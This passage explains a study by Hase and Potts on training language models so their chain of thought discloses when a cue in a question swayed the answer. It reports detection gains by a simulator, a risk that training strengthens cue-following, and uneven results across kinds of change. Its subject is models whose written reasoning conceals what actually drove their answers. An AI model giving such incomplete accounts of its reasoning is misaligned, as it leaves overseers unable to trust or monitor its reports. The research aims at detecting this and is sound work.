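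So this training changes the model being explained, but it mostly changes what the model writes. Hase and Potts don't try to stop the model from relying on cues, and they include its answers to the questions without cues in the training data to keep those answers stable. Their method trains the text to reflect the model's reliance on cues, whereas explanation penalties try to change that reliance through the explanation. On one set of questions about whether one sentence entails another, the simulator detected 87% of the answers influenced by cues, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did no better than before, which suggests that the improvement came from the text.

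Training can still accidentally change how much the model relies on cues. The training objective covers both the chain of thought and the answer, and most of the cases with extra weight are ones where the cue changed the answer. Too much weight on them therefore teaches the model to follow cues more often as well as to report their influence. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5, which kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large enough models. They report that a lower weight can both improve detection and reduce that influence.

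The gains depend on the kind of change the model has to explain. Hase and Potts measure detection with a combined score for flagging influenced answers and not flagging uninfluenced ones. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34% to 72% on cues for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. When another language model made more general changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on some data sets the improvement came from more predictable answers instead of better explanations.

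Part of the difficulty may be that the model can't predict which change it will have to explain. Hase and Potts tested this by putting the cue only in the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond. It learned to discuss possible cues but had to guess which one would appear, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator.
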